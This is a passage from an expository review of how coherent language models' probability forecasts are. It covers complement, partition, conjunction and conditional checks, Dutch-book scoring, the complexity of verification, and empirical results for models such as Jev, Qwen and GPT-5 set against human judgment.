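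Both scores depend on which questions the tester asks. Like the guaranteed profit, the log-market score can't fall when the tester adds a question, because the trader can ignore the new question. A model that answers 60 linked questions therefore has more chances to contradict itself than one that answers 14. In *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) look for the single distribution that best fits a model's conditional predictions. They note that the best fit is undefined until someone chooses how much weight each question gets. In their case study of TabPFN-v2, which makes predictions from tables of data, improving the fit to predictions of one variable from another didn't necessarily improve the fit in the opposite direction.

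Scores from different studies aren't interchangeable, even when both are profits. For a complement pair near 50%, a score of 0.01 corresponds to a ten-point gap on Paleka and colleagues' measure but a two-point gap on Andrews and Sarkar's. Andrews and Sarkar call the three contradictory answers in their stock example particularly incoherent, but those answers have a log-market score of only about 0.0009, less than a tenth of Paleka and colleagues' threshold for failure. Comparing failure rates from one study with average profits from another would require the raw forecasts.

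### The cost of checking everything together

Checks on small groups of events can miss contradictions across larger groups. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of A, B and C, and 0% to any two of them happening together. Each pair is coherent, since two mutually exclusive events can each have a 50% chance, but the probabilities of all three add up to 150%. The linear program for all six answers finds a guaranteed profit of 0.083. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) points out that a collection of factual claims can likewise be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent, and that checking every possible subset isn't feasible.

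Testing all the answers in one linear program solves this problem, but the program can become enormous. Andrews notes that the computation required is polynomial in the number of atoms and events, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of those numbers. But the number of atoms doubles with each unrelated yes/no event, so ten such events have 1,024 atoms and fifty have more than a quadrillion. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock tests, each extra day multiplies the number of atoms by four, so four days give 256.

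Some methods avoid listing every atom, but no known method is fast in every case. The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether a single distribution can match the probabilities assigned to a list of logical statements. Ordinary satisfiability, the question of whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, is the special case in which every condition has a probability of 1, because those forecasts are coherent exactly when some outcome satisfies all the conditions. Both problems are NP-complete, which means that a fast method for either would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

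*How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026), a paper listed by Situational Intelligence, asks whether one can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's answers to many conditional questions are consistent. The paper connects this question to AI systems whose safety would depend on honest predictions of unwanted events.

Emerson (2026) studies a closely related problem in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*. If one model predicts symptoms from diseases and another predicts diseases from symptoms, the problem is to decide whether both sets of predictions could come from one joint distribution. This is easy to check when the predictions are written out in full tables, but a neural network computes each answer when asked, and the number of possible questions can be exponentially larger than the network. Emerson proves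 that for such compact representations, the problem is co-NP-complete if no probability is zero. In that case, any conflict can be shown with just two diseases and two symptoms, so it is easy to confirm once found, but it is hard to show that no conflict exists among exponentially many combinations. If probabilities can be zero, a conflict may appear only along a long chain of predictions, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder.

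Estimating the nearest coherent distribution takes far fewer questions than verifying coherence. For fifty yes/no variables, a full table predicting each variable from all the others has about 28 quadrillion entries. Wu and colleagues consider a tester who asks B randomly chosen questions about d variables and fits a simple distribution in which variables interact only in pairs. They prove that, under certain limits on the distribution and the number of questions, the expected excess error over the best such fit is at most proportional to d²/B. This doesn't show that the predictions are coherent, because entries the tester didn't ask about could be inconsistent with the rest.

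Existing tests avoid this problem by keeping the number of atoms small. Paleka and colleagues' checks never combine more than three base questions. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about one day's return all come from four ranges, so their linear program has only four atoms.

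## Complements and lists of exclusive outcomes

The complement check requires the probabilities of an event and its complement to add up to 100%. The partition check requires the same of a full list of exclusive outcomes, such as each candidate winning an election.

A small error in each answer adds up over a list. If a forecaster overestimates every probability by five percentage points, its forecasts for an event and its complement total 110%. Its forecasts total 115% for three candidates, 150% for ten, and 600% for the 100 cardinals in the earlier example.

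Lists can also reveal an error that doesn't show up in complement pairs. Suppose a forecaster moves every probability halfway toward 50%. An event at 90% and its complement at 10% become 70% and 30%, which still add up to 100%. But three candidates with equal chances go from 33.3% to 41.7% each, for a total of 125%. With ten equal candidates, the total would be 300%.

Both violations occur in forecasts of real events. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In a separate conversation, it gave an 88% chance that China would do neither. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes this kind of incoherence as the norm when a forecasting system queries each event independently.

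*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a more extreme example. The question was which sector would produce the largest US stock market debut by an AI startup in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Each of four model instances saw only one of these sectors, and their probabilities totaled 250%. Even if some companies fit more than one sector, that could hardly explain so large a total.

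Most of Kotawala's results come from mixing models. He made each model's answers coherent, then took the answer for each outcome from a randomly chosen model. The combined lists were usually incoherent, with an average distance of 0.118 from the nearest coherent list. For a list of four outcomes, that means the probabilities add up to about 24 points more or less than 100%. The distance was 0.058 (about 12 points) with separate runs of a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.072 (about 14 points) with a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A system that sends each outcome to a different model can therefore break the partition rule even if every model obeys it.

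The problem almost disappears when a model forecasts the whole list at once. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models and variants this way, and each one's forecasts totaled close to 100% for more than 99% of events. The models also saw betting-market prices but didn't simply copy them. For a soccer match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, the prices for a win, a draw and a loss totaled about 103%. GPT-4o answered 70%, 20% and 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 79%, 13% and 8%.

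### Jev and Qwen3.8-27B

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) examined both checks in detail using Jev, a model from TypeSafe that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. For comparison, it also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with reasoning turned off.

The 160 items were classification questions, not questions about future events. In 100 of them, the models had to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, they had to judge whether a passage from medical research supported an answer of yes or no, or was inconclusive. The results therefore show whether the models' probabilities are consistent with one another, but not how the models would do at forecasting elections or wars.

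Every question defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applied. For each label, Li and colleagues asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. This gave 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. They also asked, once per item, which label applied.

Qwen's probabilities were measured with two readouts. The first-token readout is the probability that the model's answer begins with "yes" rather than "no". For the other readout, the model wrote its probabilities as numbers.

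| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between a pair's total and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total minus 1, keeping the sign | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

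By the first-token readout, Qwen gave both a statement and its negation probabilities below 50% in 196 of the 480 pairs. On average, it gave 11% to "the label is entailment" and only 42% to "the label is not entailment". A program that acted on any statement above 50% would often act on neither the statement nor its negation.

Jev came much closer to coherence on complement pairs, but its probabilities for the three labels totaled more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, a coherent model must give the single labels an average probability of 1/3. Jev's average was 0.380, which is 0.047 too high, so its totals for the three labels exceeded 1 by an average of 0.14. Its answers to the negated statements were only 0.007 too high on average, so the average signed error for a complement pair was 0.047 + 0.007, or 0.054.

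When the question described the complement as "either Y or Z" instead of "not X", Jev's answers were 0.043 too low. Its answers for single labels were 0.047 too high, and a pull toward 50% would produce errors close to these. As in the earlier example, the two errors nearly cancel in a complement pair, but the errors on single labels add up over a list.

Li and colleagues tested several other explanations for the difference between the two models, including random variation. They sent every question to Jev twice and measured how much each pair's total changed. They divided the average change by √2, because it contains the noise of both runs, and got a noise floor of 0.013. Jev's average gap was about five times that, so noise can't explain the gap. Qwen's noise floor, measured on 20 items, was 0.006.

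A more confident model can also look more coherent, because small errors of judgment tend to produce small gaps when its answers are close to 0% or 100%. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Li and colleagues compared the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave the original statement similar probabilities. Jev's average gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, a difference as large as in the full sample.

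Two of the labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already denote falsity, so "not contradiction" is effectively a double negative. With these labels removed, Qwen's average gap rose from 0.293 to 0.385, although it should have fallen if the double negatives had been causing the errors. Jev's average gap fell slightly, to 0.057.

Jev's average gap was 0.142 when its answer to the original statement was within 20 points of 50%, but 0.018 when it was at least 40 points away. Its contradictions therefore occur mostly in close cases, where a small shift is most likely to change a decision. Qwen's first-token gaps, by contrast, were about as large when it was confident as when it wasn't.

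A model could pass all these checks by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every complement, but neither model did this. The label that Jev rated most likely matched the reference answer on 64% of items, compared with 56% for Qwen.

These results can't be generalized to all language models. Li and colleagues tested only one model, without reasoning, and they cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the complement rule almost perfectly.

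### Two readouts, opposite errors

With the same weights, Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its complement summed to less than 1 when read from first tokens and to more than 1 when read from written numbers. A tester who used only first tokens would conclude that Qwen rejects too many statements, while one who used only written numbers would conclude that it accepts too many. Correcting either bias would make the other worse.

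The written numbers also failed in a different way. Qwen used only eight different values in 960 answers, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05, so its probabilities for a statement and its negation usually either add up to exactly 1 or miss by a lot. If Qwen writes 0.95 for both, the gap is 0.90. The 57 pairs in which it accepted or rejected both statements could account for most of the average gap of 0.122 if their gaps were about that size.

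Yang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times for a yes or no and using the share of yes answers as the probability. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.239 with this method, much worse than the 0.165 with written probabilities. One likely reason is that a model that assigns an event a 70% probability may answer "yes" all ten times, which gives 100%. Its probabilities would be far too extreme, but it could still pass a complement check by answering "no" all ten times when asked about the complement.

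Researchers have not settled which readout is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier studies that reached different conclusions. Tian and colleagues (2023) found written confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better for less common questions. *Same Answer* shows that which readout does best can depend on how a study measures the comparison, even when the model's answer stays the same. A coherence score therefore applies to a model and a readout together, so comparisons between models should use the same readout or report several.

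### Complements in simulated opinions

Some researchers simulate public opinion with language models. Each simulated person, or agent, is given its own previous probability for a claim and its neighbors' probabilities, then produces a new one. These answers become part of the next round's input, so an error in one answer can affect many later ones.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested whether these answers depend on whether the request states a claim or its complement. They replaced the claim with its complement, changed every probability p in the request to 1 − p, and left the factual evidence unchanged. In one example, a box contains a token that is either red or blue. The agent starts at 25% for red, and its four neighbors report 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%. In the transformed request, the claim is that the token is blue, the agent starts at 75%, and its neighbors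 report 20%, 20%, 80% and 80%. Both requests contain the same information, so the two answers should add up to 100%.

The experiments used three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. On 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, Qwen's paired answers totaled 1.18 on average instead of 1. When the request also included the official source about the claim, the average total fell to 0.89, so the error changed direction but remained.

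Qwen's answers for a claim and its negation also totaled 1.19 on average across 48 real claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false. For the false claims, the average total was 1.02, but the average gap from 1 was 0.29, because totals that were too high canceled totals that were too low. Some of the negations Imel and Qi wrote changed the tense or strength of the claim, so part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions.

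The red and blue tokens belong to a cleaner test of 24 imaginary worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes. All three models failed it on average, though many individual pairs passed. When Qwen saw an audit record that stated the outcome, 215 of its 288 pairs summed to exactly 1. The average gap over all 288 was 0.17, so the other 73 must have missed by about 0.67 on average, which is a serious failure when the answer was in the record.

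Random variation was not the main cause here either. Imel and Qi drew 80 answers to each request in six of the worlds, and the gaps between the average answers persisted. When the record was visible, Qwen's 80 answers to each request were identical.

They then ran a simulation in which the errors could feed back. Two groups of eight agents started with mirror-image opinions and received the same evidence, so their opinions should have remained mirror images. After five rounds, the opinions had diverged from this symmetry for every model. With the record visible, the divergence grew for Llama and Gemma but stayed roughly flat for Qwen, at about 0.23 to 0.28.

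Averaging each answer with the one implied by its complement makes the pair coherent. In the feedback simulation, this lowered the average Brier score across the two wordings for all three models. But Qwen's final score of 0.147 was worse than the 0.083 it had achieved with the original wording alone, which can happen when a good answer is averaged with a bad one.

### Is it only the wording?

A failed complement check may show only that a model is sensitive to wording. Its answer might have changed just as much if the tester had rephrased the question without negating it.

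The objection has a formal basis, since Paleka and colleagues score complement pairs and paraphrases with essentially the same formula. To learn whether negation causes a problem of its own, a tester has to compare how far the two complement probabilities are from summing to 1 with how much an ordinary paraphrase changes the forecast.

Li and colleagues didn't include a paraphrase test, and they acknowledge that they may have partly measured sensitivity to wording. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its complement gap of 0.064. They also cite an earlier audit of Jev on topic classification, in which the complement gap was only 0.016, no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Wording could therefore account for much of Jev's violation on complement pairs.

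Random sensitivity to wording is a less convincing explanation for Jev's lists. The three single-label questions differ only in the label, and random sensitivity should raise some totals and lower others, but 159 of 160 were above 1. The opening phrase, "Is it true that", might bias the model toward yes, but the "either Y or Z" questions begin the same way, and Jev's answers to those were too low.

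Imel and Qi found that, for all three models, the complement gap was two to ten times larger than the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the paraphrase changed only the sentence, while the complement version also changed the agent's starting probability and every neighbor's report. A model that gave more weight to high numbers than to low ones would pass the paraphrase test and fail the complement test. That failure would still reflect a real fault in how the model weighs information, not just a reaction to phrasing.

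The narrower objection that models overlook the word "not", as Yoon and colleagues found with factual questions, doesn't explain the main results here. Imel and Qi used positive descriptions such as "red" and "blue" in their test of 24 worlds. When they substituted explicit negations, the gaps grew for Qwen and Llama but shrank for Gemma. The first-token readout of Qwen3.8-27B fell further below the coherent average for "either Y or Z" (0.232) than for "not X" (0.169).

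There is less evidence for future events. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the question asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". This seven-point difference is larger than the five-point error in one of its complement pairs, where it gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and anyone else 55%. The paper records only whether a violation occurred, not its size, so it can't show whether rewording or complement errors are larger overall.

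Some of its complement pairs aren't exact opposites, either. In one pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the second is whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both could be no, so a coherent forecaster could give them probabilities that add up to less than 100%.

How to fix a violation depends on its cause. Averaging over several phrasings can reduce errors that vary with the wording, but it won't remove a bias that all the phrasings share.

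## Implication, conjunction and disjunction

If one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. This is a looser constraint than the complement rule, which requires two probabilities to sum to exactly 1. For example, a country that adopts the euro by the end of 2028 has also adopted it by the end of 2030, so a forecaster who gives the 2028 question 30% must give the 2030 question at least 30%.

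The same rule limits forecasts of "both" and "at least one". Suppose a forecaster gives the Democratic candidate a 70% chance of winning Michigan in 2028 and a 60% chance of winning Nevada. The chance of winning both must be between 30% and 60%, so 20% is too low and 65% is too high. The chance of winning at least one must be 70% or more, so 65% is too low.

The two chances here add up to more than 100%, so they set no useful upper limit on "at least one". The limit matters when the events are unlikely. A forecaster who gives the candidate a 20% chance in Missouri and 10% in Montana can give at most 30% to winning at least one, so 40% would be a violation.

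Psychologists distinguish single from double errors. If the forecaster gives 65% to winning both Michigan and Nevada, that is a single conjunction error, because 65% is above the chance for Nevada but below the chance for Michigan. An answer of 75% is above both, so it is a double error. For winning at least one of the two states, 65% is a single disjunction error because it is below the chance for Michigan only, and 55% is a double error because it is below both. These categories leave out the lower limit on a conjunction and the upper limit on a disjunction. Giving 20% to winning both states is just as incoherent, but counts as neither a single nor a double error.

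### The Linda problem

The best-known conjunction error comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read a description of a woman named Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist, then judged it more likely that she was a feminist who worked in a bank than that she worked in a bank. That can't be right, because the first requires the second.

A language model may pass this test because it recognizes a famous puzzle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave Jev, the model from the previous section, an original and an edited version of a similar task. In both, Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original version and incorrectly in all 500 runs of the edited one, with an average confidence of about 95% in the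 wrong answer. A score on one well-known puzzle is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles conjunctions in general.

Results on less familiar questions are better. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five recent models on everyday scenarios. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no conjunction errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 made them 5% of the time, and Mistral Large 10%. The test used only ten sets of questions, so a score of zero could be luck. Across ten languages, however, Sonnet's error rate was still only 0.5%, compared with 8.5% for Haiku.

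The same models did worse when Cho and Koshiyama made the evidence for an outcome stronger step by step. In English, the probability moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. These reversals look like failures of monotonicity and may be poor judgment, but they don't violate coherence. The rules of probability don't determine how much a given piece of evidence should count, or even in which direction, so nobody could make a Dutch book from the reversals.

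### GPT-5 and 553 American voters

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with people. It uses a study that Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues ran shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Each participant made 78 forecasts about Joe Biden and Donald Trump in three states, either Ohio, Missouri and Michigan or Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Six forecasts were about a single candidate in a single state, and the rest combined two states with "and", "or" or "given".

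Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. They ran it 553 times, once for each participant in two of the study's four groups. Each run began with a persona built from that participant's age, gender, education and state, such as a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio. GPT-5 also received the original instructions to give first impressions and had to answer as if the election hadn't been decided. It had access to only its last seven questions and answers, a limit meant to imitate human working memory.

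| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions with any error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| of which double errors | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions with any error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| of which double errors | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average gap from 1, Trump or Biden wins a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1, four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

The people made double errors in about one in five of their combined forecasts, compared with about one in a thousand for GPT-5. The people's probabilities for the four possible results in two states typically added up to more than 200%.

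GPT-5's almost perfect score on complements is less impressive than it looks, because the six single-state questions came first and the model could see its last seven answers. When it gave Biden's chance in Ohio, it could still see any earlier answer about Trump in Ohio and subtract that from 100%. By the time it reached most of the combined questions, it could no longer see the single-state answers. This may be why its combined answers were consistent with each other but not always with the single-state ones. Imannezhad and colleagues didn't vary how many earlier answers the model could see, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

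Many of GPT-5's errors may also have been tiny. Its average answers imply that Trump had about a 34% chance in Nevada and a 92% chance in Montana. If Trump won Nevada he would almost certainly win Montana too, so a sensible forecast for winning both is close to 34%, the maximum the rules of probability allow. Imannezhad and colleagues counted any excess, so an answer one point too high is a single error. A double error would require an answer above 92%.

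They interpret the pattern differently. GPT-5 made almost only single errors, and runs with more conjunction errors also had more disjunction errors (the correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people). They argue that this resembles an early "quantum" model of human judgment, which borrows its mathematics from physics but makes no claims about physics in the brain. In that model, people consider the likelier event first, and this changes how they see the other event. As a result, they can rate a conjunction as more likely than the less likely event, but never as more likely than the likelier one.

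The correlation has a simpler explanation that doesn't need quantum mathematics. Biden wins at least one of two states exactly when Trump doesn't win both. Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 30% chance of winning Michigan but a 32% chance of winning both Michigan and Ohio, a conjunction error of two points. If it keeps complements consistent, it gives Biden a 70% chance of winning Michigan but a 68% chance of winning at least one of the two states, a disjunction error of two points. Every conjunction error then has a matching disjunction error, which would account for the nearly identical rates of 18.8% and 18.7%. People break the complement rule so often that their two kinds of error needn't match. Imannezhad and colleagues warn that the correlation may come from GPT-5's error rates being so low.

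The personas' age, gender and education had no robust effect on GPT-5's error rates, so the experiment effectively compares 553 people with one model sampled 553 times. The smaller variation in the model's results is unsurprising. The conditions were also unequal, because the people and GPT-5 were both told to give first impressions, but GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which lets it reason before answering.

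Knowledge of the 2020 election result can't explain why GPT-5 did better than people. GPT-5 had presumably learned the result in training, but it gave Trump about a 55% chance in Georgia, which Biden won. A model that simply reported the result would answer close to 0% or 100% every time and make almost no errors. Imannezhad and colleagues also ran 100 of the personas on the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, and the error rates fell to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions.

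### More specific and more general claims

Older models often failed even the simplest form of monotonicity. Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write claims of uncertain truth, kept 517, and added a negated, a more specific and a more general version of each. For example, one claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and the more general version also allows the averages to be equal. They edited the versions by hand to avoid details that would give the answer away, such as adding to the specific version that left-handed people are twice as tall, which any model would have rejected.

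Freedman and Toni tested seven models from 2023 and 2024. When asked directly, the models gave the more specific claim a lower probability only 58% of the time on average, and the more general claim a higher one 72% of the time. Random answers would score just under 50%. The averages barely changed when the models were asked to think step by step, or to write arguments for and against each claim and score those. GPT-4o had the best result for more specific claims, 76%, when Freedman and Toni calculated a weighted average of the five numbers it was most likely to write.

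These scores exaggerate the incoherence because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. They reasoned that the two versions always differ by some possibility with a chance above zero. That is true, but the chance may be very small, and a model that gives 70% to both versions breaks no rule and gives a bettor no way to profit from it. The complement results don't have this problem. The probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to a total that differed from 100% by more than ten points in 72% of pairs on average, and in 59% for GPT-4o.

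Monotonicity errors still occur in questions about future events. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on groups of six nested events, each of which implied the next, with every question in a separate conversation. Across the paper's monotonicity, complement and rewording tests, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. The monotonicity test used only ten groups. A group failed if even one of its fifteen pairs was reversed, so the failure rates look worse than rates for single pairs would.

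### When a hint lowers confidence

Matta and colleagues looked for the same error in a model's confidence in its own answers. They used factual questions that take two steps. For example, "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires knowing that Steven Spielberg directed the film and where he was born. The easier version, "In which city was Steven Spielberg born?", supplies the correct answer to the first step. Anyone who can work out the answer to the full question can answer the easier one, so Matta and colleagues expected the model to be at least as confident on the easier one.

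They asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, each question sixteen times, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. On 31.0% of the questions, the model was less confident on the easier version. The rate was only 4.9% with readouts that gave nearly 100% to almost everything, but such scores leave little room for the easier version to score lower, so the low rate isn't evidence of coherence.

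Some of the 31% may be coherent. Someone who is certain that Peter Jackson directed *Jaws* and that he was born in Wellington would be fully confident about where the film's director was born. Told that the director was Spielberg, they might have only a vague idea of his birthplace. Their confidence would fall because the hint corrected their mistake, not because they had contradicted themselves. The implication that Matta and colleagues rely on is about answering the two questions correctly, but they measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. Counting only questions where the model already had the first step right would remove most of these cases.

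Chance also contributes to the 31%. If the model's true rate of agreement is 80%, the share measured from sixteen answers is typically off by about ten percentage points, so two equal confidences will often come out in the wrong order. The 31% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often this model's confidence was incoherent. Still, Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops were substantial, which noise alone would not easily explain. In five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, but judging by the standard errors, each figure rests on only about 14 to 40 questions.

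### The pattern in older models' errors

If incoherence came only from random error, violations in opposite directions would cancel out on average. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, showed that in early models they didn't. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. They then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the forecasts are coherent. One of these, which is also Paleka and colleagues' AndOr check, was

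P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Another, the same as their But check, was

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

How far a sum was from zero depended on how many more probabilities it added than subtracted. The first sum adds two and subtracts two, and sums like it came out close to zero. The second adds two and subtracts one, and came out too high. Sums with two more additions than subtractions were higher still. Human answers show the same pattern, with sums that have two extra additions about twice as far from zero as those with one. A forecaster who answered 50% to everything would also show this pattern, with sums of 0, 0.5 and 1. The larger models had smaller deviations, but none was coherent.

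Zhu and Griffiths also repeated each question five times. Answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, so variance plotted against the average formed an upside-down U. People's repeated answers show the same pattern. This is weaker evidence that the models resemble people than the sums are, because answers that average 2% can't vary much without going below zero.

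### Noise or a prior

Psychologists have two main explanations for these patterns. Both assume that people's underlying beliefs are coherent and that the errors arise when they turn a belief into a number.

According to Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining examples and counting how many include the event. They misread each example with some small probability d, taking a case where the event happened for one where it didn't, or the reverse. If the underlying belief is p, the average answer is

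(1 − 2d)p + d.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed the other explanation in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020). Here people count correctly but don't fully trust a small sample. Someone who has imagined a single rainy day shouldn't conclude that rain is certain. They therefore combine the sample with a prior, an initial expectation centered on 50%. With N examples, of which x include the event, and a prior of strength β, the answer is (x + β) / (N + 2β). On average, this comes to

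(N / (N + 2β))p + β / (N + 2β).

The two formulas are identical when d equals β / (N + 2β). For instance, eight examples and a prior of strength 1 give the same averages as a 10% chance of misreading. In both cases, a belief of 0% becomes 10%, and a belief of 90% becomes 82%. Both explanations therefore predict the pattern in the sums. The coherent parts of the answers cancel, but in this example each probability also includes an extra 0.1. These extras cancel if the sum adds and subtracts equally many probabilities. Otherwise, they leave 0.1 for each addition beyond the number of subtractions.

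Pulling every answer toward 50% by the same proportion keeps the answers in order, so on average it wouldn't put a conjunction above one of its parts. Both explanations therefore need a stronger pull on combined events, which comes from more misreading in one and fewer examples in the other. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 5% chance of happening and a 2% chance of happening together with another event. If d is 0.1 for the single event and 0.2 for the conjunction, the average answers are 14% and 21%, which is a conjunction error.

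Since the averages can't separate the two explanations, a tester has to look at how much the answers vary. If the model misreads one example in ten, its repeated answers about an event it treats as impossible will sometimes be 0%, sometimes 12.5% and occasionally 25%. If it counts correctly and applies a prior, it never finds an example of the event, so it answers exactly 10% every time. The variance reaches zero only at averages of 0% and 100% under the first explanation, and at 10% and 90% under the second. Any extra randomness in writing down the number would make this difference harder to detect, so the test would need many repetitions of questions about nearly impossible and nearly certain events.

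Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't favor either explanation. They prefer the one with a prior because predicting the next word can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, which also combines a prior with evidence. That description assumes the order of the evidence doesn't matter, which they concede may not strictly hold for words in a sentence. Their argument makes the explanation plausible for language models but doesn't test it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, add that a model may fail a test like this because of how the question is phrased, even if it has the underlying ability.

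Neither explanation accounts for GPT-5's errors in the election experiment. Both predict that the probabilities of four exclusive results will total 1 + 2d, or 120% in the example above. GPT-5's totals missed 100% by only 0.1 points on average, so d could be at most 0.0005. Its answers showed almost no pull toward 50%, at least when it could see its last few answers. People's totals missed 100% by 125 points on average. A pull toward the middle can't be the whole explanation for that, because someone who answered 50% to every question would miss by only 100 points.

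## Conditional probabilities

Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing the House and, if it does, a 60% chance of passing the Senate. Its chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. This is the product rule, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), which Paleka and colleagues test with their Cond check. A model that gave the same first two forecasts but a 40% chance of passing both would fail the check, with a log-market arbitrage score of 0.011. Checking only that the bill is no more likely to pass both chambers than to pass the House would miss this error, because 40% is less than 50%.

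A Dutch book against this model needs a conditional ticket, which pays $1 if the bill passes both chambers, pays nothing if it passes only the House, and is refunded if the bill fails in the House. The bettor buys one at the model's price of 60 cents, along with six tenths of an ordinary ticket on the House vote for 30 cents. If the House rejects the bill, the bettor gets 60 cents back and is down 30 cents. If the House passes it, the six tenths of a ticket pays 60 cents, which also leaves the bettor down 30 cents, plus $1 if the Senate passes it too. Together, the two purchases are equivalent to a ticket on the bill passing both chambers that costs 30 cents. The model prices that ticket at 40 cents, so the bettor sells one to the model at that price and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

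The rule extends to longer chains of events. If the president has a 50% chance of signing the bill once both chambers have passed it, the chance of all three events is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. The CondCond check compares this product with the model's direct forecast for all three. Small errors build up along the chain. A model that was ten points too high at every step would imply 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%, and would fail the check if its direct forecast were the correct 15%.

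### The law of total probability

The ExpEvidence check relies on the fact that an event can happen either with or without some other event, and its probability is the sum of the two:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a drought, and wheat prices have a 70% chance of rising if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of a rise is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 35%.

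The overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it must lie between them. A forecaster who gives an event a 35% chance overall, but 40% if there is a drought and 45% if there isn't, is incoherent however likely the drought is. More generally, a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast whatever the news should already have raised it.

This check is easy to pass without forecasting well. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes it. A model that treats every pair of events as independent passes both this check and the product rule, because probabilities can be coherent even if they imply that droughts have no effect on wheat prices. Neither check can show whether a model has given a condition the right weight.

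OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, often failed each of the three conditional checks. Measured by the log-market score, it failed the product rule on 41% of the sets built from forecasting websites and 66% of those built from news articles. The corresponding rates were 30% and 54% for the three-event chain, and 47% and 45% for the law of total probability. Across the forecasters in that study, violations of the product rule and the chain correlated with accuracy more strongly than violations of most other checks did.

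### When the condition fails

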